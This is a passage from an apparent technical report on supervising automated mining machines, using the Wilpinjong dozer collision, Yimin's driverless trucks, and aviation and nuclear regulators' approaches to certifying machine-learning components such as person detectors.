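Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why supervision so often fails in this way. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people with the rest, which usually includes watching the automation for rare faults. The company installed the automation because it does the job better than a person, yet it asks a person to check that the automation is working properly. Skills also fade without practice, so supervisors may be least prepared when they have to take over. Someone who switches to a dozer in an emergency has a few seconds to get a feel for the situation, whereas Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled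 plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge also wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She cited Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which used a task modelled on wartime radar watches. Participants watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, so "impossible" is too strong. But a safety function at the lowest integrity level may fail at most once in ten demands, and the participants exceeded that failure rate even in the first half-hour.

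The 12-pass limit did little to keep a supervisor alert. At assumed speeds of 4 km/h pushing and 7 km/h reversing, a dozer using the full 135 metres of a slot would take a little over three minutes per pass, so it could work for about 38 minutes before anyone had to reconnect. Reconnecting also shows only that someone is at the controls, and that person may not have looked behind the dozer.

Mackworth's watchers had one dull task, but the trainee had too much to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a situation closer to the trainee's in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability was constant, participants caught only about a third of its failures. They caught about 82% when its reliability varied, and nearly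 all of them when watching the gauges was their only task. The implication for mines is that people are most likely to miss a machine's failures when the machine is dependable and they have other work to do while supervising it.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to let an automatic prompt replace one's own checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a flight task an aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid failed to mention an event, these participants missed it about 41% of the time. People without the aid missed about 3% of the same events on the same gauges. The participants were students rather than trained controllers, so the percentages may not carry over to a mine. At Wilpinjong, though, attention went to a dozer that had requested help and not to another that had sent no request.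 The second dozer had no means of detecting the excavator, so the lack of a request was no evidence that it was operating safely.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Mines have settled on very different ratios:

| Machines | Number per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless haul trucks | About 100 | A Chinese supplier's claim |
| Driverless haul trucks | About 25 | A controller's own account |
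| Semi-autonomous dozers | Up to 4 | Practice at mines |
| Automated drills | 3 | One control room's workstation |
| Semi-autonomous underground loaders | 3 | Crews' choice after finding 4 too tiring |

The first figure is CiDi's, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report the others. The loader figure, from the Northparkes mine, is the most useful because the crews tried both ratios. One person could control four loaders, so a demonstration would have shown that four was feasible. The crews learned how tiring it was only after longer use. The controller with 25 trucks called the work "relentless", even with a colleague to build the digital roads.

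Haulage controllers also get few breaks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote a researcher who often saw them go six hours without one, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, because nobody could replace them. Six hours is 12 times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Her limit doesn't apply directly, because these controllers are busy rather than bored, but fatigue probably makes them less likely to notice a rare event.

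Research on robots offers a formula for the largest number of machines that one person can handle. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues estimate it as

N = NT/IT + 1

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the person then needs to deal with it. Suppose a dozer can push for ten minutes by itself and then needs three minutes of help. The result is 4.3, which agrees with the usual limit of four dozers.

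That ten-minute figure applies to production, though. If an excavator enters the slot when the dozer is 20 metres away, the dozer reaches it in about ten seconds at 7 km/h. Replacing ten minutes with ten seconds in the formula gives 1.06, or one dozer. The same person can therefore run four dozers productively but protect people from only one, and only by watching it constantly. A supplier that quotes a ratio should say which hazards it expects the supervisor to handle at that ratio.

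Wilpinjong started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, had three in 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. The NSW Resources Regulator found that the mine's risk assessment had not covered whether more machines, moving more often, needed additional controls. On the day of the collision, staff had moved dozers by remote control at least five times, an unusually high number. By contrast, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe another dozer operation where trainees began with two machines and worked up to four.

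### Ten seconds to react and no way to stop the dozer

The trainee might just have had time to act if they had been looking at the right picture. Ten seconds is enough to recognise an excavator, select the dozer and stop it, if nothing else goes wrong. But a supervisor who glances at each dozer once a minute has a one in six chance of looking during those ten seconds. A haul truck travelling at 40 km/h would leave less than two seconds to act.

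Bainbridge gives a sensible rule for such cases. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, an automatic response is necessary whatever the expense, and if no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a dozer on a bench can stop while someone works out what is wrong, and it loses only a few minutes of pushing.

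The excavator operator was the first to know about the collision, but he had no authority over the dozer and could only ask for it to be stopped. The trainee could override any of the machines at any time. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), an interim account published a month after the incident, the operator's radio call failed because of the channel selected and other radio traffic, and he had no other way to stop the dozer. By the time he reached the control room on another channel, it had stopped.

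A stop button in the excavator operator's cab could have prevented most of what followed the first impact, though not the impact itself, because he was facing the other way. If he had taken three seconds to press it, the dozer would have spent about 11 fewer seconds pushing and striking his excavator.

### Automatic stops, portable stops and an override

After the collision, the mine gave the excavator and the dozers a shared positioning system. When a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre, the system raises an alert, and at 20 metres it stops the dozer. It also stops a dozer if the excavator enters that dozer's active slot. These protections apply whether the dozer is driving itself or a person is driving it remotely.

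At 7 km/h a dozer covers the five metres between the alert and the stop in 2.6 seconds. That leaves a busy supervisor too little time to do much, so the automatic stop provides nearly all the protection. The 20 metres also include part of the excavator's length. The mine should therefore measure the gap between the two machines after a stop, with the dozer at its highest reversing speed and the ground at its most slippery.

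Everyone who enters the zone now has to carry a portable device, which they can use for any reason to stop all the semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. The zone was about 330 metres from corner to corner, so a worker anywhere in it could stop every dozer there without having to identify the dangerous one, find a radio channel or persuade anybody. A device left in a pickup is no use, however, and the mine keeps a register of who has taken one.

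The system also allows a 30-second override of an automatic stop, so that staff can recover a dozer that has touched the boundary. Some override is necessary, because a stopped dozer would otherwise have to stay beside the excavator. But 30 seconds is generous, since a dozer at 7 km/h could travel 58 metres in that time, nearly three times the stopping radius. A safer override would permit only slow movement away from the excavator and end as soon as the operator released a button.

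The area camera now also has its own screen, and operators must talk to the control room at a set point whenever they enter or leave. Crewed machines must stay at least two slots away from an active slot. If the 30 slots divided the 300 metres equally, two slots measure about 20 metres, roughly the automatic stop distance. Routine work that follows the rule should therefore seldom trigger the stop, so staff have less reason to use the override.

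### Replacing an earth bank with an electronic boundary

In the interim account, mines were asked to check that they had a suitable physical barrier between crewed and semi-autonomous machines. But by October, according to the NSW Resources Regulator, Wilpinjong no longer needed earth banks inside the dozers' zone with the new equipment in place.

The bank was an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often. The bank behind slot 16 was there at the start of the shift but had gone by the afternoon. A production supervisor and a mine examiner had inspected the area at about 10.30 a.m., and the investigators found that supervisors had not identified the missing or damaged bank. An electronic boundary follows the excavator, so nobody has to rebuild it after each move.

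But a bank, unlike the electronic boundary, works without power, satellites or radio, and it gives some warning to the driver of any vehicle, even one without the right equipment. The new boundary depends on working electronics in both machines, and the excavator's Leica unit was broken on the day of the collision. A checklist at the start of the shift will catch a unit that is already broken but not one that fails later in the shift. The dozers should therefore require a continuous signal from every crewed machine in the zone, and stop if they lose any of those signals.

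An invented example shows how much protection the mine gives up by removing the bank. Suppose the bank is missing in one out of 20 dangerous approaches and the electronic stop fails in one out of 100. Replacing the bank with the stop would reduce unprotected approaches from one in 20 to one in 100. Keeping both would reduce them to one in 2,000, if the two failed independently. The excavator already produces the material for a bank as it cleans the bench, so the extra cost may be modest. The mine could reasonably leave out the bank where dozers change slots every hour, but the case for removing it everywhere is much weaker.

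Before the accident, the mine's risk assessment had listed electronic collision avoidance controls as a possible addition to the bank. The mine left them out because it considered them not "reasonably practicable", the limit that Australian safety law places on a company's duty to reduce risk. The excavator had these controls a little over four months after the collision, so they were technically possible in 2019, but this doesn't show what they would have cost in 2015 or whether a suitable product existed when the mine made its assessment.

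Beyond cost, the regulator's criticism is that companies often assume their existing controls are adequate because no accident has happened yet, and rely on procedures where a stronger engineering control exists. It wants them to ask "why not?" about an additional control instead of "why?". A mine could make that question harder to avoid by recording each control it rejects, the price at the time and a date to review the decision. It should also repeat the review each time it gives a supervisor another machine to oversee.

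### Trucks without cabs at Yimin

After the collision at Wilpinjong, someone could climb into the dozer and drive it away. The trucks at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia, have no cabs, so any intervention has to be remote or use equipment that staff bring to the truck. The fleet started in May 2025, according to Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet of 100 5G-A connected* (2025).

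The network gives remote staff at least a view of the trucks. Charged EVs' *Chinese mine deploys 5G-A unmanned electric mining trucks* describes a link that carries high-definition video from the trucks and scheduling instructions from the cloud, with a delay of 20 milliseconds. EVMagz adds that it connects the trucks to control centres. Public accounts don't make clear whether anyone there can steer or brake a particular truck. GSMA's *5G in Verticals in China 2022* (2022) describes a network at another Chinese mining company, Pangang, that supports remote control of dump trucks, but this doesn't show whether staff at Yimin can do the same.

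A faster network would barely improve a remote operator's chance of saving someone in front of a truck. Huawei lists the trucks' top speed as 50 km/h. At that speed, a truck moves 28 centimetres during the 20-millisecond network delay and another 28 metres if the operator takes two seconds to react.

The trucks' response to a network failure is also uncertain. SlashGear's *These AI-Driven Trucks Are Doing A Lot More Than Just Moving Coal* mentions a "recovery control system" that keeps the trucks safe without human help, but does not explain how it works or whether it covers a lost connection. Soha's *100 xe tải khai tự hành tự tránh chướng ngại vật*, a Vietnamese report based on Xinhua, describes trucks that stop safely by themselves after a serious failure, but those trucks are at Heidaigou, a different mine in the same region.

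A second Vietnamese report, Soha's *Phát hiện 100 xe tải không người lái, không buồng lái*, relies on Sina Finance and suggests that Yimin's arrangements were unfinished. By the end of 2025 the fleet had run for more than 180 days, but control of blind spots and a complete emergency response mechanism were still planned for the project's next phase. An earlier version of the mechanism may well have existed, but a mine should have a complete one before it starts running 100 trucks.

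A remote stop command cannot reach a truck that has lost its connection, so the truck must detect the lost connection and stop by itself. If a truck travelling at 50 km/h waits two seconds for a missing message and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it travels about 60 metres before it stops. On a slippery ramp it would need a much greater distance and might slide out of its lane, as the trucks at Jimblebar did.

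Restarting could be harder than stopping. If an outage halted all 100 trucks and someone had to spend five minutes checking the surroundings of each one before releasing it, the checks would take one person more than eight hours. The mine plans to expand the network to support more than 300 trucks, and checking that many would take more than 25 hours. Staff would be under great pressure to release the whole fleet with one command.

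People may be close to the trucks when that happens. SlashGear describes the operation as having "zero humans", but it also quotes the mine's director as saying that road repair and maintenance can continue while the trucks drive. Because the trucks have no cab, no recovery driver has to climb aboard one that might move off, but staff need a short-range controller or a towing method that works without the main network. An inspector could settle most of these questions in an afternoon by cutting the connection to a loaded truck on a slope and noting where it stops, whether it stays there when the connection returns and how staff then move it.

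### Why keep a human veto

Even if people supervise poorly, a mine should not necessarily leave them out. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024), in *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, cite an estimate that human error contributes directly or indirectly to 70–90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants, but they caution that such figures depend on how each study defines and calculates error. At Wilpinjong, the definition could include the excavator operator who passed the end of the bank, the supervisors who missed the gap and the managers who rejected collision avoidance, and a definition that broad would almost certainly produce a high percentage.

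Accident statistics also leave out the accidents that people prevent. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field too often treats variation in what people do as a liability, when it is an "indispensable asset" that makes most safety measures work. For example, when the autonomous drill strayed into a crewed area in 2018, its boundary check could not help because the boundary itself was wrong, but workers saw the drill and had it stopped.

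The best argument for a veto is that people can recognise a hazard nobody put on the list, including a mistake in the automation's own instructions. They do it best when they are near the hazard, have time and are already looking at it. The drill was slow and the workers were beside it, whereas the trainee at Wilpinjong had none of those advantages.

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, take the opposing view in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. They criticise plans for AI that rely on people as the "ultimate barrier" and assume those people can exercise meaningful control. In their industry, a safety barrier usually combines engineered equipment with specific tasks for people, and companies define both for each site. Technical barriers should also, as far as practicable, keep working when other systems fail.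 By that standard, "the operator monitors the dozers" would count as a barrier only if the mine also named the event, the signal that reveals it, the action required and the time available.

The two positions conflict less once the mine estimates how often each safeguard fails. Suppose an automatic stop misses one dangerous approach in 100, and a supervisor catches half of those it misses. Together they miss one in 200. If the automation makes the supervisor complacent enough to catch only a tenth, they miss one in 111, which is still slightly better than the automatic stop alone. The danger comes when the mine accepts a cheaper stop because someone is watching. If that stop misses one approach in 20, the pair misses one in 40 even with the more alert supervisor.

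A veto is therefore worth keeping, provided the mine doesn't use it to justify weaker automatic protection. As with driverless trucks, anyone should be able to stop a machine, but no one person should be able to cancel an automatic stop.

A mine can measure how much credit to give the supervisor in its safety calculation. Bainbridge warns against creating extra failures in the working system to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. A simulator avoids that problem. The mine could replay camera views in which an excavator enters one slot while a dozer in another has a fault the supervisor must diagnose, with the usual ratio of dozers to supervisors and late in a shift. If supervisors stop the right dozer in time in 12 of 20 trials, the mine can use 60% as a first, rough estimate. Without such a test, it should count the supervisor's contribution as zero.

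## How aviation and nuclear regulators treat learned systems

Aviation and nuclear regulators have long approved machines whose failure can kill, and both now have to decide how far to trust learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a detailed method for deciding this, mainly in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper describes what EASA is likely to expect from applicants, but it isn't law.

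In November 2025, EASA followed with *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The notice covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal is meant to connect those specifications to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the industry standard that should supply much of the technical detail was also still a draft on 2 October, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Mines that borrow from aviation would therefore be using an unfinished framework.

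### Levels of authority

EASA classifies learned systems into levels by how decisions and actions are divided between the system and its user. The last column of the table below applies these levels to a person detector in a mine.

| EASA level | What the system does | The person's authority | A person detector at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Marks people on a truck driver's screen |
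| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full | Advises the driver to slow down |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | Brakes, but the driver can override it |
| 2B | Decides and acts, and can reallocate tasks with the person | Partial | Shares the driving with a driver |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person who can then step in | Limited | Stops a driverless truck that a controller oversees |
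| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Stops a driverless truck that nobody oversees |

The same neural network could appear in every row. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, which closely resembles a controller supervising 100 trucks. The highest authority the system can have determines its level, even if people normally use it for less. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

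EASA also tells applicants to classify the whole task instead of each small function, since nobody supervises every small function of an ordinary machine. For mines, the drawback is that a driverless truck is classified as Level 3A because a controller can step in, even though the controller has no time to do so when a fitter walks onto the road. It would be better to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, a question that EASA (2026) suggested to other regulators in September in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*.

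The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter limit. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority. On a haul road, a controller would then have to approve braking after the system detected a fitter, and the truck would reach the fitter before the controller could act. The principle suits decisions that allow time for thought, such as whether to reopen a bench below a moving slope.

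### The limit on critical functions

The scrutiny a system receives depends only partly on its authority. Aviation engineers also assign each component a development assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, from A for catastrophic effects to D for minor ones. The level sets how rigorously they must develop and check the component. Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a failure that could kill a small number of passengers is normally classed as "hazardous", which corresponds to level B. A person detector whose failure could kill the fitter would belong at about the same level.

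In Issue 02, EASA says it will at first accept no learned component at level A or B. It has limited experience with the guidance and does not yet have an agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only at level D. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that the 2025 proposal also limits criticality at first and prohibits learning during operation.

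A supplier cannot escape the limit by arguing that the detector is only a small part of a larger system, because EASA rules out lowering the level of items within a learned component. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, interpret this to mean that the learned part must meet the full rigour of its assigned level. The supplier would have to change the design so that a detector failure alone could no longer kill anyone.

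The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also begins with less critical uses, but it develops its requirements from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what new kinds of evidence were needed without exposing passengers to much risk. The FAA agreed to a method of compliance after Collins described the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results. A mining regulator could start the same way, with a system that gives advice an engineer can check.

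### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation normally assures software by tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it. EASA's "learning assurance" extends this to behaviour that comes from data. EASA draws the process as a W because the developer verifies the model twice, first after training and again on the computer that will run it. For a truck's person detector, the steps would be:

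1. **Set requirements.** Engineers work out what the truck's safety demands of the detector, including how it should recognise inputs outside its operating conditions.
2. **Define the operating conditions twice.** The first definition covers the truck, with its roads, weather and speeds. The second adds details that matter to the model, such as camera contrast and blur from vibration. The limits can depend on one another, so that the permitted speed falls as the dust thickens.
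3. **Specify the data.** The developer states where the images must come from, how accurate the labels must be, how to prevent corruption and how completely the images must cover the operating conditions.
4. **Prepare and check the data.** The developer collects and labels images, divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing, and checks each set against the specification.
5. **Train and verify the model.** The developer records how the training was done, measures performance on independent data and tests whether small changes in the image alter the result.
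6. **Move the model to the truck.** Training usually takes place on powerful computers, so the developer must show that converting the model for a smaller one hasn't made it worse.
7. **Verify it again.** The developer tests the converted model on the truck's hardware, installs it and checks the complete system against the original requirements.

Both mine-image studies described earlier stop at step 5. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that changing the computer after approval requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds. A mine that replaces a truck's computer should therefore ask the supplier for that analysis, even if the software version stays the same.

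Step 5 also includes an unusual demand, a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than it did in testing. One textbook limit, which holds whatever the true error rate, is

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test encounters, M is the number of candidate models the developer compared on them, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 3,000 encounters, one model and a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. If the developer tried 1,000 versions on the same encounters and kept the best, it grows to 4.1 points, because one version may have won by luck. Getting back to 2.2 points would take about 9,900 encounters. This is why the test data should stay untouched until the developer has chosen a model. (The 3/n rule gives a tighter result for a single model that makes no errors.)

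The formula assumes that the new encounters resemble the test encounters. EASA therefore also wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small boxes and checking how much data each contains. The number of boxes grows quickly, like the combinations of posture, light and dust counted earlier. Ten conditions with five ranges each make almost 10 million boxes, and most of them are empty. A mine can, however, leave out combinations that never occur there.

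Mathematical proof can cover some cases that tests miss. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how the program Reluplex proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Those networks took only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. A slope model with similar inputs could be required to satisfy a rule such as "if only the wall's speed rises, the risk score must not fall", and a proof could cover every permitted input. Nobody can write down which combinations of millions of pixel values show a crouching fitter, so a person detector has no equivalent property to prove.

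### Explanations for different people

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how a system produces its results. It divides explanations into two classes according to who needs them.

Operational explanations help the people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, anticipate what it will do and understand its decisions. Development and post-operational explanations are for engineers, certification staff, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need much more detail about how the model works. They may need to find where it performs badly, link its outputs to its inputs or reconstruct an accident. EASA also wants the system to record data to monitor its safety in service and support investigations.

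A mine controller looking at a stopped truck needs an operational explanation, such as "stopped for a possible person, 40 metres ahead". An investigator needs the images, the detector's scores, the software version and its test results in similar scenes. Showing the controller all of this would only slow them down.

The fitter doesn't clearly belong to either class. EASA asks applicants to list the end users who will interact with the system, and its operational examples are trained people who use the system in their work. A fitter who crosses a haul road doesn't operate the truck and may never see its screen. Mines should therefore add people exposed to a machine as a separate audience and inform them through external signals such as the "safe to approach" light.

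EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to explain a model fully, and expects other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. The pilots' association disagrees and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. Its position would rule out nearly any neural network that detects people in images, however well it performed. As in the earlier dispute over readable models, EASA's approach is more sensible for person detection, which engineers can test in staged trials. The pilots have a stronger case on slope forecasts, because testers can't stage slope failures.

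### Consequence and autonomy at nuclear plants

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers but sets no binding rules. According to the paper, the scrutiny an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on how autonomous it is.

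A system's autonomy and the damage it could do both matter because a person can sometimes catch a mistake before it causes harm. A program that sorts maintenance reports has little autonomy and can do little damage. One that adjusts the flow of cooling water could contribute to an accident before anyone reacts, so it needs far more evidence. The US nuclear regulator's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes a scale of autonomy that runs from machines that inform human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention.

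Canada's nuclear regulator defines a "graded approach" as one that matches the depth of analysis and documentation to the risk and to the characteristics of the facility. This would suit mines, where the same detector may work beside a locked, empty road at one site and beside 500 crewed vehicles at another.

Nuclear plants have a well-established safeguard against faulty control systems. A separate protection system measures quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron levels, and shuts the reactor down when one passes a limit. It can still act if a learned controller makes a mistake, because it doesn't depend on the controller. As with the runtime monitors described earlier, most of the evidence of safety then has to come from the conventional system, which engineers already know how to test.

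The British regulator also limits how much reliability a plant may claim. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) says that, in general, the claimed rate of system failure from a common cause should be no lower than once in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel equipment, the limit may have to be once in 10,000 or once in 1,000. The rule would be useful in mines. A supplier with two learned detectors, each missing one person in 1,000, might multiply the figures and claim one miss in a million. If both networks learned from similar images, an assessor applying the British principle would probably allow a claim nearer one in 1,000.

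For computer-based safety systems, the same principles call for two separate lines of evidence: evidence that the developer worked to a high standard throughout, and an independent examination of the finished system, including its tests. Learning assurance and the AMLAS method mainly cover the first. For the second, a mine could have a team with no ties to the supplier stage its own encounters, using scenes the developer has never seen.

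The existing rules may also have gaps. The US regulator's 2024 review, *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, looked for guidance that AI might make inadequate, including passages that implicitly assume a person will carry out an action. Mines have the same kind of gap, as the loss of warnings between drivers at Jimblebar showed. Before automating a task, a mine should look for the unwritten safety work that people do along with it.

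### A person detector and a slope adviser under both schemes

Suppose a supplier submits two learned systems. One detects people in front of a driverless truck and triggers the brakes. The other forecasts slope failures and suggests which benches to clear, but an engineer decides.

| | Person detector | Slope adviser |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI level | 3A | 1B, or 1A if it only forecasts |
| Effect of a failure | Could kill someone immediately | Could kill a crew if the engineer relies on it |
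| Position under EASA's Issue 02 | Outside the guidance, and too critical for initial approval | Within the guidance, but acceptable only if failure has limited consequences |
| Position under the nuclear scheme | High consequence, high autonomy | High consequence, low autonomy |

Under Issue 02, EASA would not accept the person detector as the fitter's only protection. Even at a lower criticality, the supplier would need guidance for Level 3, which exists only as a draft. The file would then need evidence from all seven steps and results for each posture, distance and level of dust. EASA also expects a learned system to be at least as safe as an equivalent traditional one. For the truck, the traditional system could be a simple rule that stops for every lidar return. If the rule missed two people in 3,000 staged encounters and the learned detector missed six, a large drop in needless stops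 would not make up for the difference.

A nuclear regulator would ask first what stops the truck when the detector fails. The supplier might answer with a conventional layer made up of tags and a simple radar rule. In an earlier example, a mine without locked gates could tolerate one missed person in 2,000 entries. The chance of a miss is

P(both miss) = P(conventional layer misses) × P(detector misses the people that layer misses)

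If the conventional layer misses one person in 100, the detector can miss up to one in 20 of those people and the two layers together will still miss only one in 2,000. By the 3/n rule, 300 successful trials would support the conventional layer's figure and 60 would support the detector's. Testing the detector alone to one in 2,000 would take 6,000 trials. The calculation holds even if the two layers don't fail independently, because the detector is tested only on people the conventional layer has missed.

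Finding those 60 scenes at random would take about 6,000 encounters, so testers would save nothing. But engineers can predict many of a simple layer's failures, such as missing an untagged visitor crouching against a parked pickup, and testers can stage those scenes. This would be harder if the first layer were another neural network, because its failures are harder to predict. The saving depends on the staged scenes being a fair sample of the layer's real failures, which an independent team should check.

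The aviation system most similar to a truck's detector may be a camera system that looks for other aircraft. EASA and Daedalean examined such a system together with its tracker and runtime monitoring in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks II* (2021). A mine should likewise assess a detector together with the software that uses its output to stop the truck.

The slope adviser would get through EASA's process more easily because the engineer keeps full authority. The supplier would still have to show that its data represent the mine's rock and weather, and few collapses are available to include in those data. If it tested one model on 74 independent collapses, as many as in the largest set described earlier, the formula from step 5 would give a margin of 14 percentage points. If the model caught 95% of them, the supplier could claim only that it would catch about 81% of similar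 collapses in future.

How critical the forecast is would depend on how the mine uses it. In its September paper, EASA says that a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but needs it if they rely on the output without that check. An engineer who repeats the forecast with the inverse-velocity method verifies some of it. The engineer cannot verify a warning this way for a wall where the method finds no trend, but the mine loses only working time if it heeds a false warning. The dangerous case is an all-clear, which people cannot verify by waiting to see whether the wall falls.

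A nuclear regulator would also ask how much autonomy the adviser has. It has little on paper, but if the mine stops employing a full-time geotechnical engineer and a shift supervisor follows the adviser's recommendations, the adviser effectively makes the decision. The mine should then treat it as more autonomous and produce more evidence. Radar alarms with fixed limits would act as the conventional protection, and the adviser should not be able to silence them.

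### How mines differ from aircraft and reactors

Aircraft of the same type are built to the same design, and the regulator approves the type before airlines use it. Mines all differ, so a detector that passed its tests in red dust in Western Australia may perform differently in snow and coal dust in Inner Mongolia. Even within one mine, the roads move as the pit deepens. Approving the truck alone would therefore provide much less assurance than an aircraft's type certificate does.

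Suppliers and mines could each provide part of the evidence. The supplier would test each truck model and software version once, under a wide range of conditions, and each mine would run a smaller test on its own roads. A fleet as large as EACON's would spread the cost of the supplier's tests over thousands of trucks. Suppose the supplier has shown a miss rate of one in 1,000. A site test of 300 encounters has a 95% chance of producing at least one miss if the true rate at a new mine is one in 100, but only a 45% chance if it is one in 500.

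A site test of that size can therefore detect a serious deterioration but will often miss a smaller one. The mine also has to measure its dust, light and road layout and compare them with the supplier's operating conditions. It can repeat those measurements every shift, but it needs to stage a new set of encounters only when its conditions move outside the tested range.

The other main difference, which favours mines, is that a truck parked on level ground with its brakes on needs nothing further to remain safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its critical systems have to keep working. A reactor can shut down, but its fuel goes on producing heat that the cooling system has to remove. Immediately after shutdown, a large reactor still gives off about 200 megawatts.

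Frequent detector failures are tolerable in a truck, as long as the truck stops each time. If a landing system failed as often, each failure could create an emergency. It is therefore reasonable to set lower requirements for a truck's learned component than for an aircraft's, provided the truck can reliably detect when the component isn't working. Being able to stop helps less on a slippery ramp, where the truck may slide, and on a busy road, where frequent stops tempt people to override them.

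A mine can also keep people out by closing a haul road and letting trucks run only while the gates are locked, whereas aircraft have to share airspace. If nobody can reach the road, a missed detection harms no one, so the detector could be assigned a much lower criticality. The mine would have to show that the gates work and that everyone has left, which is far easier than proving that a neural network recognises every possible person.

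Many mines don't use this advantage fully, because they run crewed and driverless vehicles on the same roads. A contractor who comes for one day to repair a pump also lacks some of the protections that pilots and passengers have, such as pilot training on a specific aircraft type and air traffic controllers who keep aircraft apart. A mine with mixed traffic therefore has a weaker claim to lighter scrutiny than one with a closed road.

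EASA's present limit is too strict for mines to copy exactly, because it would keep learned detectors out of life-critical braking even where they would catch people whom tags and radar miss. The reasoning behind the limit applies better to mines. There is still no agreed way to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability for a learned component, so a mine should not let a person's life depend on one alone. It can still use the detector to trigger additional stops, while relying on locked gates and conventional sensors, whose reliability engineers already know how to prove.

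## What mine safety and machinery law requires

Aviation regulators approve a learned component before lives depend on it, whereas Australian mine safety law relies more on a general duty. A mine operator must keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and must work out what that means for a driverless truck. European machinery law is closer to aviation's approach because it sets requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine.

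A mine has a general safety duty even where no law mentions AI. If a truck hits a fitter, a court can ask whether the company did what it reasonably could to prevent it, whatever software the truck was running. Codes and guidelines are evidence of what a competent company should have known.

### Western Australia's code of practice

The Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote its code with mine operators and equipment manufacturers and issued it in 2015. It covers driverless trucks, loaders, drills and dozers at surface and underground mines. The code isn't law, and a mine may use another method that is at least as safe. However, a court may rely on it to decide what was reasonably practicable, and an inspector may cite it in a notice that orders a mine to fix a danger or stop work.

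In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" a recommendation. Nearly all the advice about the control system is a recommendation. Most of the legal requirements concern people. Workers must be competent, a documented assessment must confirm their competence, and the mine must consult, retrain and reassess them when the equipment or the way of working changes.

The central recommendation is that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a manned one could reasonably be expected to be, even when the system loses communications. That last condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that driverless trucks are half as dangerous as crewed ones while connected and ten times as dangerous while disconnected, and that they are disconnected 1% of the time. Their average danger compared with crewed trucks is

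0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.6

The fleet is safer on average but still does not meet the code's condition, because the mine also has to make the comparison for the hours when the fleet is disconnected.

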